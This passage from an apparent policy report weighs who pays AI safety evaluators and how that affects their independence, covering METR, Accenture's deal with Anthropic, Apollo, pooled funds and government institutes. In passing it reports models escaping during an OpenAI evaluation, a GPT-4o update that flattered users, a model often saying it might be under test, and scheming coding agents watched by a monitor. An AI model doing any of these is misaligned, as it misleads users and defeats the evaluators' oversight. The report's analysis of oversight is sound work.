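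These redactions also weaken METR's main answer to people who doubt its independence. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible. Outside scientists would still have to trust that evaluators were not lying, but they could check the evaluators' scientific judgement and notice when a developer had chosen an overly friendly evaluator. It matters much less who an evaluator's friends and donors are if readers can make these checks, but readers of the Anthropic assessment mostly could not.

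### The AI Evaluator Forum's rules

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, has tried to turn these principles into common rules. Its standard, AEF-1, is about 19 pages long and comes with a checklist that evaluators fill in for each report. METR used AEF-1 for its Frontier Risk Report and, according to METR's *Careers*, also helped write the standard.

*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) quotes the main provisions on money. The system's provider must not exercise "organizational or financial control" over the evaluator. The evaluator must disclose potential conflicts of interest, including equity stakes, and must say whether any of its staff on the project also work for the provider or a direct competitor.

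More than 100 people signed an open letter from the forum in September 2026, in a personal capacity, after several developers had called for embedded evaluators. Its conditions on payment, set out in AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), are stricter in places:

- Frontier AI companies should not own or govern the evaluator.
- The evaluator should have no other significant commercial business with them.
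- It should accept no payment or other reward that depends on its findings.
- Its funding should give it confidence that it will keep its income after unflattering results.

Without donations, a developer could still satisfy the ban on contingent payment by paying an evaluator $3 million in advance, whatever the result. The condition that the evaluator keep its income would be harder to meet, since a developer that disliked the report could decline to hire the evaluator again. A donor-funded evaluator is safer on that point because the developer it evaluates does not control its budget.

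The letter also calls for access equal to that of highly privileged employees, and for redactions to be temporary and limited to critical interests such as security, privacy and intellectual property. Current arrangements do not meet these terms. Transluce's chief executive signed the letter, but Transluce says its access at OpenAI is not comparable to an employee's. Anthropic could redact "any non-public information" from the autumn assessment, a much broader power than the letter would allow. Evaluators seem to have accepted weaker terms because they would otherwise have had no inside access, and their donors' money could not buy better terms.

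### Staff who move between evaluators and developers

Bak-Coleman's main complaint about AEF-1 is that its conflict-of-interest questions miss common cases. The checklist asks about simultaneous employment, so an evaluator who left the company last month, has just finished consulting for it or is waiting for a job offer can truthfully answer "no".

The checklist has already missed potential conflicts of interest. One member of the METR team that assessed Anthropic was in talks with Anthropic about a job, but the checklist recorded "No" for simultaneous employment. METR disclosed the talks in the assessment, where Bak-Coleman found them, so the broader disclosure policy brought out information that the checklist had missed. In another case, a researcher who had recently left OpenAI for METR worked on the Frontier Risk Report, which covered OpenAI, and the earlier job did not appear in that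 report's checklist.

Disclosing the job talks was clearly better than silence, but it left the incentive in place. If the job would pay $300,000 more a year, and the evaluator thinks a harsh report would cut the chance of an offer from 60% to 40%, writing that report would cost them an expected $60,000 in the first year alone. METR advertises base salaries "competitive with top AI labs", which should make leaving less tempting, but a nonprofit cannot match the shares a developer can offer. METR could take people off an assessment once they start discussing a job with the company being assessed.

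Recent employment needs a less strict rule. Bak-Coleman points out that the scientific journal PNAS treats competing interests as relevant for 48 months. PNAS requires authors to disclose such interests and does not bar everyone who has them. Four years of disclosure would add only one line to a form, while a four-year bar on former developer staff would exclude many of the people who know where a company's tests are weak, when skilled evaluators are already scarce.

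Competitors can also have an interest in the result. Bak-Coleman notes that AEF-1's rule against financial control applies to the company under evaluation but not to its rivals. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire is now one of OpenAI's embedded evaluators. If Anthropic still holds the stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would not prevent the assessment. The announcements do not indicate that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. Still, OpenAI might reasonably worry that Goodfire's report will be harsh, and OpenAI's critics might reasonably worry that Goodfire will be cautious to avoid looking partisan.

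### Friends, colleagues and a revocable invitation

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answers "No." Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had compared embedded evaluators with the supervisors that banking regulators sometimes place inside banks. Gyges thinks the comparison is badly wrong because a bank supervisor works for the government and has legal powers, whereas METR stays only as long as Anthropic lets it.

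METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre, Constellation, which also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties to a client would probably have to step aside. METR's policy is to disclose such ties when it cannot remove them, which lets readers discount a report but gives them no good way to know by how much. In a laboratory experiment by Moore and colleagues, advisers leaned towards their clients even when paid a flat fee. Working beside Anthropic's staff every day may therefore affect METR's judgement more than who pays its wages, although it is also how METR learns what to look for.

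METR could reduce the problem fairly cheaply by having people without such ties write the conclusions, but it may struggle to find enough of them among its staff, which Gyges puts at about 35. Gyges also considers that far too few people to oversee a company with thousands of staff. METR has said that it does not provide meaningful oversight. The objection is strong against the claim that METR supervises Anthropic, but much weaker against the narrower claim that six people with good access can investigate a few important questions and publish what they find.

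The threat of losing access is harder to address. METR published reviews of Anthropic's risk reports five times between October 2025 and November 2026. The repeated invitations show that Anthropic tolerated criticism, but they also give METR more to lose. If METR expects ten more years of useful access, it may soften one report to protect that access, even for entirely public-spirited reasons. Donations cannot prevent this, but a legal duty to admit an evaluator could, as could a contract in which the developer promises access for a fixed period whatever the evaluator publishes.

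### Donors who own shares in developers

Bak-Coleman and Gyges also object to the donors. Bak-Coleman describes a loop in which billionaires who invest in AI companies also fund charities that support evaluators, and staff move among the companies, charities and evaluators. Bak-Coleman asks whether the public would accept evaluators of oil companies if their money came from charities tied to the oil industry.

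Gyges links METR's funding to investors in Anthropic. METR began at the Alignment Research Center, which Coefficient Giving funded. According to Gyges, Coefficient's main funders are investors in Anthropic, and its former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. METR appears to have mostly cut its direct tie to Coefficient. But Gyges reports that METR's recent funding includes $10 million from a RAND programme that Coefficient funded, and suspects, while admitting to having no proof, that everyone expected the money to reach METR. If the $10 million is part of the $71 million that METR announced, it is about 14% of that total.

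This could bias a report only if a donor cared about the share price, METR knew or guessed this, and METR valued the next grant more than an honest finding. Passing the money through RAND makes it harder for the donor to pressure METR, but also harder for readers to see who the donor is.

How much of a donor's wealth is in a developer's shares also matters. If a donor has $10 billion, of which $500 million is in a developer's shares, halving the share price costs the donor 2.5% of their wealth. If $8 billion is in those shares, it costs 40%. Knowing that a donor has invested in Anthropic is not enough to distinguish these cases, and as Bak-Coleman points out, AEF-1 does not require donors to disclose their holdings.

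Bak-Coleman expects defenders to reply that some billionaires have moved their stakes into charitable vehicles. Such a transfer is an improvement because the donor can no longer spend the gains, but the charity still has a reason to want the share price to rise. A foundation with $5 billion in a developer's shares can give away twice as much if those shares double in value, and its staff may believe that the extra grants would do a lot of good.

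METR replies that its donor list is broad and that it refuses money from companies and their employees. The list would be more convincing if it included amounts. METR could publish every gift above, say, 2% of its annual budget and ask those donors to report, in broad bands, what share of their wealth is in frontier developers. Readers could then see whether donors with large AI holdings supplied 5% of its income or 60%. METR could also extend its ban to investors whose holdings exceed some threshold, but that would be expensive if many of the people willing to pay for AI evaluation made their money in technology.

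Shared donors and advisers can also reduce the benefit of using several evaluators. In its letter, the forum asks developers to use more than one organisation so that different viewpoints emerge. METR and Transluce are both in OpenAI's pilot, and Rajiv Dattani, a METR board member and its former chief operating officer, was a founding adviser to Transluce. One shared adviser is unlikely to make two research teams think alike, so dependence on the same few funders is probably the greater concern.

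### How steady donations are

Donors often give large sums at irregular intervals. METR's income rose sharply between 2024 and 2026, and Epoch AI's listed gifts from Coefficient Giving have been uneven in timing. Coefficient gave it $8.5 million in April 2025. The next listed gift came eleven months later and provided $2.74 million for a project that tracks data centres. Coefficient added $600,000 for computing in July 2026, then the $22.7 million in October. That last gift makes up about two thirds of the money in Coefficient's five most recent listed gifts, so a lot can depend on a single decision by one donor. Epoch AI may not have run short between gifts, because a large gift can cover several years.

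An evaluator's costs are mostly fixed, so it cannot easily shrink in a bad year and then recover. If METR's 35 employees each cost $500,000 a year including overheads, it spends $17.5 million a year and its $71 million would last about four years. If it doubled its staff to keep up with more developers, the money would last about two years. It would also have to spend more on security. METR reported in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems. It believed they had not reached anything sensitive, but an organisation with staff inside Anthropic and OpenAI will attract more determined attackers.

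An evaluator could also lose several grants in the same year if its donors' wealth is in AI shares and those shares halve in value, even though the models already in use would be just as dangerous. Multi-year commitments help only if the donors have set the money aside, since a promise to pay from next year's investment gains is worth less if the market falls.

An endowment would solve this by paying for evaluations from investment income. To spend $17.5 million a year at a withdrawal rate of 4%, METR would need about $440 million, roughly six times what it raised in its best six months of fundraising. The endowment would also have to avoid shares in AI companies, or METR would have the same conflict of interest that its critics see in its donors.

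## Evaluation paid for by AI developers

Developers have more money for evaluation than any donor, and they can fix a model before anyone outside the company uses it. They run about two thirds of the evaluations in their system cards in-house. They can also hire an outside evaluator or pay into a fund that chooses evaluators for them. Both options make the results somewhat more independent of the developer, but the developer can still withdraw the money.

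### What in-house teams can do

An in-house team can test a model during training, switch off its safeguards and read internal records without negotiating a contract. Outside evaluators often saw only the final version, shortly before release, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Apollo, a company that tests whether models covertly work against their developers, argues that tests of the final version could not have caught the problem that let OpenAI's models reach Hugging Face's systems, because the problem arose much earlier in development. But the models escaped during one of OpenAI's own evaluations, so in-house testing was not enough either.

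Early testing also makes it cheaper to fix the problems that testing finds. Suppose a faulty safeguard takes six weeks to repair and each week of delay costs the developer $50 million. If a team finds the fault eight weeks before the planned release, the repair causes no delay. If an outside evaluator gets the model three weeks before release and finds the fault on the first day, the repair delays the release by three weeks, which costs $150 million. The developer might act on the first finding and ignore the second, even though the hazard is the same.

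The disadvantage is that the developer sets the schedule, pays the testers and decides what they may publish. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that outsiders working inside a company may achieve little if their findings have little influence on its decisions. Employees have the same problem and cannot easily complain about it in public.

### Testing to a release date

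In the Financial Times's *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (2025), eight people familiar with OpenAI's testing said that staff and outside groups now had days for some tests that had once taken months. Testers had six months with GPT-4 before its release in 2023, and one of them said that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only after two months. OpenAI replied that automation had made its tests more efficient. Its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, said the company had a good balance of speed and thoroughness.

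Both accounts could be right, because automation helps with some tests much more than others. Software can mark a set of questions overnight, but an expert looking for a way to draw out a model's hidden skill may need many attempts. If the expert has a 10% chance of finding one in any given week, the chance rises to 34% after four weeks and 94% after 26. A developer could partly make up for a shorter testing period by hiring more experts, if they can work in parallel.

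In April 2025 OpenAI let commercial measures outweigh testers' doubts when it released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and agreed with them too readily. Some expert testers had said the model's behaviour seemed slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because automated tests and user trials looked good. It withdrew the update within days, admitted that launching it had been the wrong decision and promised to let concerns about behaviour block future releases. Flattery is not a dangerous capability, but OpenAI also makes the release decisions that depend on tests for dangerous capabilities, and likeable models do well in user trials.

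A developer can also finish testing a model and release it before publishing the results. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published its model card, a shorter form of system card, about three weeks later. Google said that the first release was experimental and that it had tested the model internally, but customers had no published results to confirm the testing until the card came out.

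Time was also short before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Apollo received early versions less than two weeks before the release. The model's outputs mentioned so often that it might be in a test that Apollo would have needed much longer to learn anything useful, so it declined to give a formal assessment. Anthropic reported this in the system card. It also disclosed that its staff, under time pressure, had used the model to debug the software that evaluated it, though it did not consider this a significant risk for that model. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing both facts, but it kept to its release date.

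A developer can also benefit when a test is missing. In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken a California safety law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's own policy required. OpenAI had rated the model's cyber skills as high. It replied that the policy required those safeguards only if the model could also work autonomously for long periods, and that proxy tests suggested it could not. OpenAI was still developing a direct test of that ability. The dispute was partly about the policy's wording, but a developer has less reason to pay for measuring an ability if it can treat the ability as absent while it is unmeasured.

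In these cases, developers decided how much evidence was enough while a release was pending. None of the cases shows a developer releasing a model it had found to be catastrophically dangerous. An outside evaluator would be in a stronger position with a contract guaranteeing it eight weeks, but the developer would have to agree to the contract.

### Anthropic's agreement with Accenture

Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes the largest announced plan for a developer to pay an outside evaluator, which dates from September 18, 2026. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads the work, which includes evaluating and red-teaming models, assessing their alignment (whether they pursue the goals their developer intends) and testing their safeguards. Accenture's evaluators are to work inside Anthropic with access comparable to an employee's, so they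 can observe models during training, talk to staff and check whether the company keeps its safety commitments.

Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years, or at least $200 million a year on average, in building capacity for this kind of work. At the $500,000 per person assumed earlier for METR, $200 million would pay for 400 people, more than eleven times METR's staff. But the figure is an expected investment, not a contract price, and could include training, software and offices as well as evaluations.

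Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic pays directly for Accenture's evaluation, although the announcement says that pooled or government money would be better. Anthropic's reason for paying directly is that neither source exists yet. It also acknowledges that there are no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it, and says that it remains responsible for the safety of its models.

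This admission is unusually frank, and critics can hold Anthropic to it. If a suitable pooled fund appears, Anthropic will have little excuse to keep paying Accenture itself. Until then, the admission does not protect the evaluator.

Accenture was already a large customer of Anthropic. In December 2025 the two companies announced a group that would train about 30,000 Accenture staff. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called Accenture's use of the coding tool Claude Code "our largest ever deployment", according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and Accenture Team to Help Businesses Deploy AI*. Accenture also helps sell Claude. According to Anthropic, the companies planned a joint service for chief information officers adopting AI for software development, and products for regulated industries such as health care.

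### The case against Accenture and the case for it

The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter came out on the day of the Accenture announcement. It does not name Accenture, but Accenture fails the letter's condition that evaluators have no other significant commercial business with the developer.

An invented example shows why the condition matters. Suppose Accenture makes a profit of $20 million a year on $200 million of evaluation work, and makes $500 million a year from helping clients to use Claude. If a critical report delayed a new model and reduced that $500 million by 5%, Accenture would lose $25 million, more than its whole profit from evaluation. Accenture would still have a financial reason to avoid the critical report even if Anthropic guaranteed the evaluation fee whatever the findings.

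Accenture's other interests partly offset this. Eight days before the Claude partnership, it announced a similar one with OpenAI, which TechInformed says would give tens of thousands of Accenture staff ChatGPT Enterprise. If a bad report put clients off Claude, Accenture could sell some of them ChatGPT instead. This makes Accenture less dependent on Anthropic, but also gives Anthropic reason to question whether a harsh report is entirely disinterested. Accenture would also suffer if a model it had approved harmed its clients. It therefore has more reason to look for leaked data and faulty code than for help with biological weapons, because most victims of a biological attack would not be its clients.

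Defenders of the agreement usually argue that serious evaluation needs more people than a nonprofit can supply. The pseudonymous blogger claudenews (2026), in *The awkward honesty of Anthropic paying its own evaluator*, calls this the practical answer rather than the principled one, and complains that Accenture wears "a lot of hats for one head." Anthropic instead argues that Accenture knows how businesses use AI and will bring that knowledge to the tests.

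The defence is reasonable for work that needs many people, such as checking whether safeguards hold up across dozens of business uses. It is weaker for the hardest dangerous-capability tests, which depend on a small number of virologists and offensive-security specialists. Accenture's 30,000 trained staff have learned to use Claude, which is a different skill from virology or offensive security. With $200 million a year, Accenture could hire the specialists, but it would take many of them from the nonprofits and government institutes that already struggle to match developers' pay. The amount of good evaluation might then rise much less than the spending.

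Anthropic was able to work with both a large firm and a small one. Less than a month after its arrangement with Accenture, it gave six METR employees similar access without paying METR. The two arrangements could complement each other if METR, or another body with no commercial tie, repeated a sample of Accenture's tests.

The critics have interests of their own. Several people who signed the forum's letter run organisations that would compete with Accenture for evaluation work, and the condition on commercial business would exclude Accenture but not most of those organisations. Some also have ties to industry. Bak-Coleman points out that the chief executive of one forum member, Guidelight, was previously a policy and ethics adviser at OpenAI and a programme director at Longview Philanthropy, which funds AI safety work. But a past job is a weaker tie than a current partnership worth millions,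 and the forum's condition is good regardless of who benefits.

Reuters' *Anthropic, Accenture To Invest $2 Billion in AI Model Evaluation* (2026) reports that Accenture's shares rose 7% in extended trading, so investors seem to have liked the deal. They may have expected evaluation to be profitable, or expected the closer relationship to bring Accenture more of its ordinary business, the possibility that worries the critics.

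### Commercial evaluators and their other sales

A company that sells model evaluations can charge for its labour, but it must also fund work that no client orders, such as developing new tests or following up a result after the contract ends. Apollo and the security firm Irregular fund some of this work with money from products and investors.

Apollo was a nonprofit project until January 2026, when it became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. One reason it gave was growing demand for its evaluations, which it doubted a nonprofit could meet at scale (Apollo Research, 2026). It raised money from investors for a separate product team, while donors continued to support its governance work and some of its research.

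The product, Watcher, monitors AI agents that write and run code. One part blocks dangerous actions, such as leaking data or deleting a company's code, as they happen. The other lets security teams review past sessions. Watcher has a free version and a paid one for large organisations. Apollo Research's *Announcing Watcher Live* reports that it catches 93% of serious failures and wrongly flags fewer than 1% of harmless actions.

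Product sales can fund evaluations whose results nobody buys, but the sales have to be fairly large. Suppose Apollo spends $2 million a year on evaluations without a paying client and makes a profit of 20 cents on each dollar of Watcher sales. It would need $10 million in sales to cover the evaluations, and its investors would have to accept spending all of that profit on them. Apollo's governance rules make this somewhat more plausible. It has reserved two board seats for independent directors who may put the mission first, though the board had only three seats at the time of the announcement, so a single mission director could be outvoted.

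The subsidy also works best when the product and the evaluation draw on the same knowledge. Someone who learns how a coding agent hides a mistake can use that knowledge in both Watcher and a test for scheming. Few businesses would buy a product that detects novices trying to grow viruses, so a company that relied on product sales would probably neglect evaluating biological risks.

An evaluator's priorities can also change for reasons unrelated to money. According to Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026), evaluations are now the second priority in its scheming research, behind studying how scheming arises, because tests of current models cannot show what the next generation will do. Apollo still calls evaluation campaigns central to the agenda, and *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) reports that six of its staff are spending four months inside OpenAI. The pilot gives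 them narrower access than OpenAI's chief executive had promised, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

Irregular, formerly called Pattern Labs, tests models' cyber skills in simulated networks where AI systems play both attacker and defender. Anthropic's system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's for o3 and o4-mini cite its work. TechCrunch's *Irregular raises $80 million to secure frontier AI models* (2025) put the firm's value at $450 million, so its investors are paying for capacity now in the hope of later sales. For them to make ten times their money, Irregular would have to be worth about $4.5 billion, which it could not reach by selling evaluations to a few developers for a few million dollars each. It would need to sell security to many other businesses, which could eventually make it less dependent on the developers it tests.

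### When the evaluated company is also a customer

Apollo Research asks the organisations it works for to pay a fair market price, the opposite of METR's policy. Apollo's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) explains that evaluators deserve fair pay and that other ways of paying may become promising later. Apollo refuses any fee that depends on the outcome and accepts no separate grants or investments from organisations it evaluates. Staff with a financial interest in a company take no part in evaluating it.

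These rules are sensible, but they do not mention product sales. Apollo published them two months before it announced its product team. It now says it is prioritizing companies at the frontier of developing or using AI agents, which could include the developers whose models it tests.

Suppose a developer pays Apollo $2 million a year for evaluations, whatever they find, and another $8 million for Watcher. The developer could not reduce that year's evaluation fee in response to a harsh report, but it could cancel Watcher without giving a reason. The rule against fees that depend on the outcome would then protect only a fifth of Apollo's income from that developer.

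Watcher also gives Apollo an incentive in the other direction. It works with Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, and businesses have more reason to buy it if they think coding agents are dangerous, so Apollo could gain from an alarming report about either tool. But a developer could also hurt Apollo by blocking Watcher from working with its tool. These pressures may partly cancel out, though a reader cannot tell how much.

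Apollo could remove most of the problem by refusing to sell Watcher to any developer it evaluates. That would probably lose it little revenue, since only a few companies are frontier developers and thousands of others use coding agents. It would still have to disclose that it sells a remedy for the dangers it reports.

### Safeguards when the developer pays

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes a broader set of protections. It describes a market in which private auditors, both nonprofit and for-profit, would check developers' safety claims using non-public information. Its many contributors include staff of Apollo, METR and Transluce, and some contributors' employers could sell or carry out such audits. Contributors did not necessarily endorse every claim.

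The paper grades audits on four levels by how much confidence they provide. It describes the first, where auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them, as the peak of current practice. It recommends the second, which requires more access and covers the whole company, as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. At the fourth, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to do this.

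To protect auditors' independence, the paper calls for compulsory disclosure of financial relationships, standard contract terms that stop developers from shopping for a lenient auditor, and cooling-off periods for people who move between auditors and industry. It also calls for urgent work on alternatives to payment by the audited company. It suggests that developers, donors, investors and insurers pay for public checks on the quality of audits, and that policymakers create a body to oversee the auditors.

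Another safeguard is to limit how much of an evaluator's income can come from one client, as financial auditing already does. Under the international ethics code for accountants, a firm that earns more than 15% of its income from one listed company for two years running must disclose this and arrange an outside review. After five years, it normally has to stop auditing that company.

The limit would be hard to apply to AI. An evaluator with five frontier developers as clients would have to get at least 25% of its income elsewhere. A new evaluator with one client would exceed the limit immediately. A sensible version would give new evaluators a few years to comply, and would count grants and product sales as well as fees.

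The same limit would be far too weak for Accenture. Its revenue in the 2025 financial year was about $70 billion, so even $200 million a year from Anthropic would be 0.3% of the total. The limit would have to apply to the part of Accenture that does the evaluating, or to all the business Accenture does using Anthropic's products.

Rules on shares are simpler. US rules already bar accountants who work on an audit from owning shares in the client. Many of the best AI evaluators used to work for developers and may still hold shares, which Koivula and Tlaie note they usually cannot sell for some time. Apollo keeps such people off evaluations of the company whose shares they hold, which seems about right because they can still evaluate other companies. A one-year cooling-off period after leaving a developer could work the same way. If five of an evaluator's 20 specialists had recently left OpenAI,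 the other 15 could evaluate OpenAI while those five worked on Google's models.

Developers describe their own practice in much looser terms. The Frontier Model Forum's 2025 technical report on third-party assessments treats outside tests mainly as a way to confirm in-house results, make them more robust or fill gaps in expertise, and the developer decides when it needs them. That suits a developer that wants to learn from the tests, but it does little for a reader who wants to know whether the developer chose a friendly evaluator. Standard terms and disclosure would help that reader and cost developers very little money.

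### The AI Safety Fund

The developers already have one pooled fund, the AI Safety Fund, which the Frontier Model Forum launched in October 2023 with more than $10 million from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropists. It was meant mainly to support new ways of evaluating and red-teaming models for dangerous capabilities.

An independent nonprofit, the Meridian Institute, managed the fund at first. The Forum took over in 2025 after Meridian closed. Late that year, the Forum announced a little over $5 million for 11 projects in areas including biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI agents. The average grant was therefore somewhat under $500,000, about a fifth of the opening section's $2.4 million budget for testing one model.

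The fund supports research into methods but does not assign evaluators to its members' new models, so a developer can contribute without agreeing to anyone testing its next release. The fund is also very small by the industry's standards. Anthropic's spending with Accenture is expected to average $200 million a year, a rate that would match the fund's original $10 million in less than three weeks.

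The change of manager matters for independence because the developers' own industry body now runs a fund that pays people to study its members' products. This doesn't necessarily bias any grant, but an applicant who hopes for a second one has a reason not to annoy the Forum's members.

### A fund that grows with AI spending

In 2025, Koivula and Tlaie proposed a much larger scheme, in which each leading developer would pay 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI (money for long-lasting things such as data centres and chips) into an AI Assessment Fund. The fund would choose and pay the evaluators. The top companies' capital spending ranged from $19 billion to $100 billion, so each would pay about $10 million to $50 million. Koivula and Tlaie compare this to the average audit fee of a large American company.

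The same rate would raise much more now. The table uses the 2026 spending plans that Amazon, Alphabet and Meta gave investors early that year. Microsoft's financial year ends in June, so for Microsoft the table uses four times the $37.5 billion the company spent in the last quarter of 2025.

| Company | Capital spending in a year | Contribution at 0.05% |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | About $200 billion | $100 million |
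| Alphabet | $175–185 billion | $90 million |
| Microsoft | $150 billion | $75 million |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $63 million |
| Total | About $655 billion | About $330 million |

These totals overstate what the companies would owe, because they include spending on Amazon's warehouses and on data centres that serve ordinary cloud customers. If only a quarter of the spending counted as AI development, the fund would raise about $82 million a year, which would still pay for 34 of the $2.4 million budgets.

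Some of the most important developers would also owe little under the formula. OpenAI and Anthropic have rented most of their computing from other companies, so much of the capital spending behind their models appears in the accounts of Amazon, Microsoft and others. A developer with $2 billion of its own equipment and $20 billion of rented computing would owe $1 million, all of it on the equipment it owns. Charging for rented computing as well would raise its contribution to $11 million, but the fund would then have to avoid charging both the developer and the company that owns the chips for the same chips.

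Capital spending is also a poor guide to what evaluation costs. If five developers each released four important models a year, and each model needed a $2.4 million evaluation, the total would be $48 million. Doubling that to cover permanent staff and secure facilities gives $96 million, less than a third of the $330 million in the table. The fund could charge a lower rate, or save the surplus for years when AI spending falls.

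### Whether a voluntary fund would survive

A developer could leave the fund. At the full rate, Alphabet would pay $90 million a year, enough to buy more than 35 evaluations at $2.4 million each from evaluators of its own choice. If it left, it could still read whatever the fund published about its rivals. It would lose some credibility, but might care less about that after an embarrassing report, which is when the fund would most need it to stay. Amazon's departure alone would cut the fund's income by about 30%.

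A lower rate would make leaving less tempting, and so would payment in advance. If every member deposited three years of contributions and forfeited the deposit on leaving, the fund would have time to finish its work and look for other money. But a member that had paid could still refuse access to its next model, so the contract would also need to require access and penalize members that withheld it. The fund would also need rules for developers that never joined. Without their help, it could test models that anyone can download, but it could not examine closed models before release.

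Pooling reduces each developer's power over the evaluator, because the fund would still pay an evaluator that criticised Meta, for example. But if every member wants milder tests, the fund could put all the evaluators under the same pressure at once. Gujarat's central pool operated alongside random assignment, repeat checks and a regulator that could close factories. A voluntary AI fund would have none of these by default.

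Koivula and Tlaie want an independent nonprofit to run the fund with advice from industry and civil society. They would also require that more than one person check important decisions, that evaluators rotate after a set period, and that evaluators have a protected way to report interference. They suggest sanctions for companies that retaliate. These rules would help, but the fund would also decide who qualifies as an evaluator and which methods to approve. Developers could influence both decisions without interfering with any individual report. For example, they might argue for security requirements that only a large consultancy can afford, or object that a severe test is unrealistic. The board should therefore hear developers' advice in public and give them no vote on either decision.

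Antitrust law is another reason for caution, because the members compete with one another and US law prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Paying jointly for tests looks fairly safe, since it does not fix prices or limit what anyone sells. The legal risk would grow if members used the fund to share release dates, agreed to boycott an evaluator, or used test results against a rival.

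A case from the boiler industry shows how the last of these can happen. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers writes boiler safety standards, and its committees include volunteers from industry. One volunteer was an executive of the leading maker of a boiler safety device. His company helped to arrange an official-looking letter from the committee's chairman that cast doubt on the safety of a rival's device, and its sales staff showed the letter to customers. In *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982), the Supreme Court held the society itself liable. An AI fund would run a similar risk if one member's employee helped to write a finding about another company's model.

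An independent manager could deal with most of this by receiving each developer's plans separately and never passing them on. The contributions could also reveal private information. If each company contributed a fixed 0.05% of its AI spending, anyone who learned that a company had paid $45 million could multiply by 2,000 and find that it had spent $90 billion on AI, a figure it may not publish separately. The fund could publish contributions in broad bands, so that readers could see who paid most without learning each company's exact budget.

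Because members could choose to leave, the fund would be much stronger if they agreed not to release any model until it had passed the fund's tests. But that agreement would worsen the antitrust problem by restricting what competitors could sell, and a customer or a rival might sue. A compulsory levy would avoid much of this difficulty, because the companies would be obeying a law and would not need to agree with one another.

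## Government budgets, levies and operating licences

A government can fund evaluations from taxes, so it does not need to sell the results. It can also require developers to pay for evaluations, give evaluators access, or delay a model's release until it has been tested. So far, governments have spent public money on evaluations much more than they have used these powers over developers. Britain and the US test frontier models at public expense but rely on developers to grant access voluntarily. The EU can order a developer to give access, but it is better known for its rules than for its testing.

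### Public evaluators in late 2026

The UK's AISI, part of the government's science department, has more than 100 technical staff. Its budget appears to be roughly $80 million a year, since ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) puts the American centre's $10 million at about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced another £120 million for AISI in October, which Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* gives as $161 million. Spread over three years, that would raise AISI's annual budget by about two thirds.

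AISI publishes many of its results, including the cyber tests described in the opening section. It also gives grants to outside researchers. Its Challenge Fund offered £5 million in awards of up to £200,000, and its Alignment Project began in 2025 with £15 million from a coalition that included Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business. These grants mostly pay for safety research rather than tests of particular new models.

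The same Treasury package includes an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic. The lab will use AI to detect biological threats, so the credits do not pay for judging either company's models. But it would be a poor choice to do so later, since it could be getting twice as much from the developers as from the public. (The credits probably cost the developers much less than their face value.)

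In under four years, the American centre has gone from being the US AI Safety Institute to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a name it took in 2025, and then to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The Institute for Progress, a think tank, put its funding for the 2026 financial year at about $15 million, but that includes a loan from a government technology fund. Its regular funding is $10 million, which would pay for 33 people and no computing if each employee cost $300,000 a year including overheads.

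CAISSI published a detailed evaluation of the Chinese developer DeepSeek's models in 2025, but by August 2026 it had stopped publishing such reports, and members of Congress were asking why. It still works with outside companies. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes DualChem, a test to help government agencies judge the risks AI models pose in chemistry. Scale sells data and evaluation services to AI companies, and Meta bought 49% of it in 2025. A government that uses Scale's tests should therefore have someone else check how the tests score Meta's models.

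The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, has more than 125 staff, many of them lawyers and policy specialists. It has the strongest legal powers of the three. Since August 2026 it has been able to demand documents from the makers of general-purpose models, order access to a model for its own evaluation, and appoint independent experts to help. The Commission can fine a company that refuses up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In 2025 the Office offered about €9 million in contracts for outside help with testing for biological, cyber and other severe risks.

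| | UK: AISI | US: CAISSI | EU: AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | About $80 million a year, plus a new £120 million | $10 million a year, plus a loan | Part of the Commission's budget |
| Staff | More than 100 technical staff | A small team with no permanent director | More than 125, including lawyers and policy staff |
| Access to models | By agreement with developers | By agreement with developers | Can order it |
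| Publication | Regular test results | Stopped by August 2026 | Mainly rules and guidance |
| Outside evaluators and researchers | Grants, many of up to £200,000 | Partnerships such as the one with Scale | About €9 million in contracts |

### What tax funding leaves unsolved

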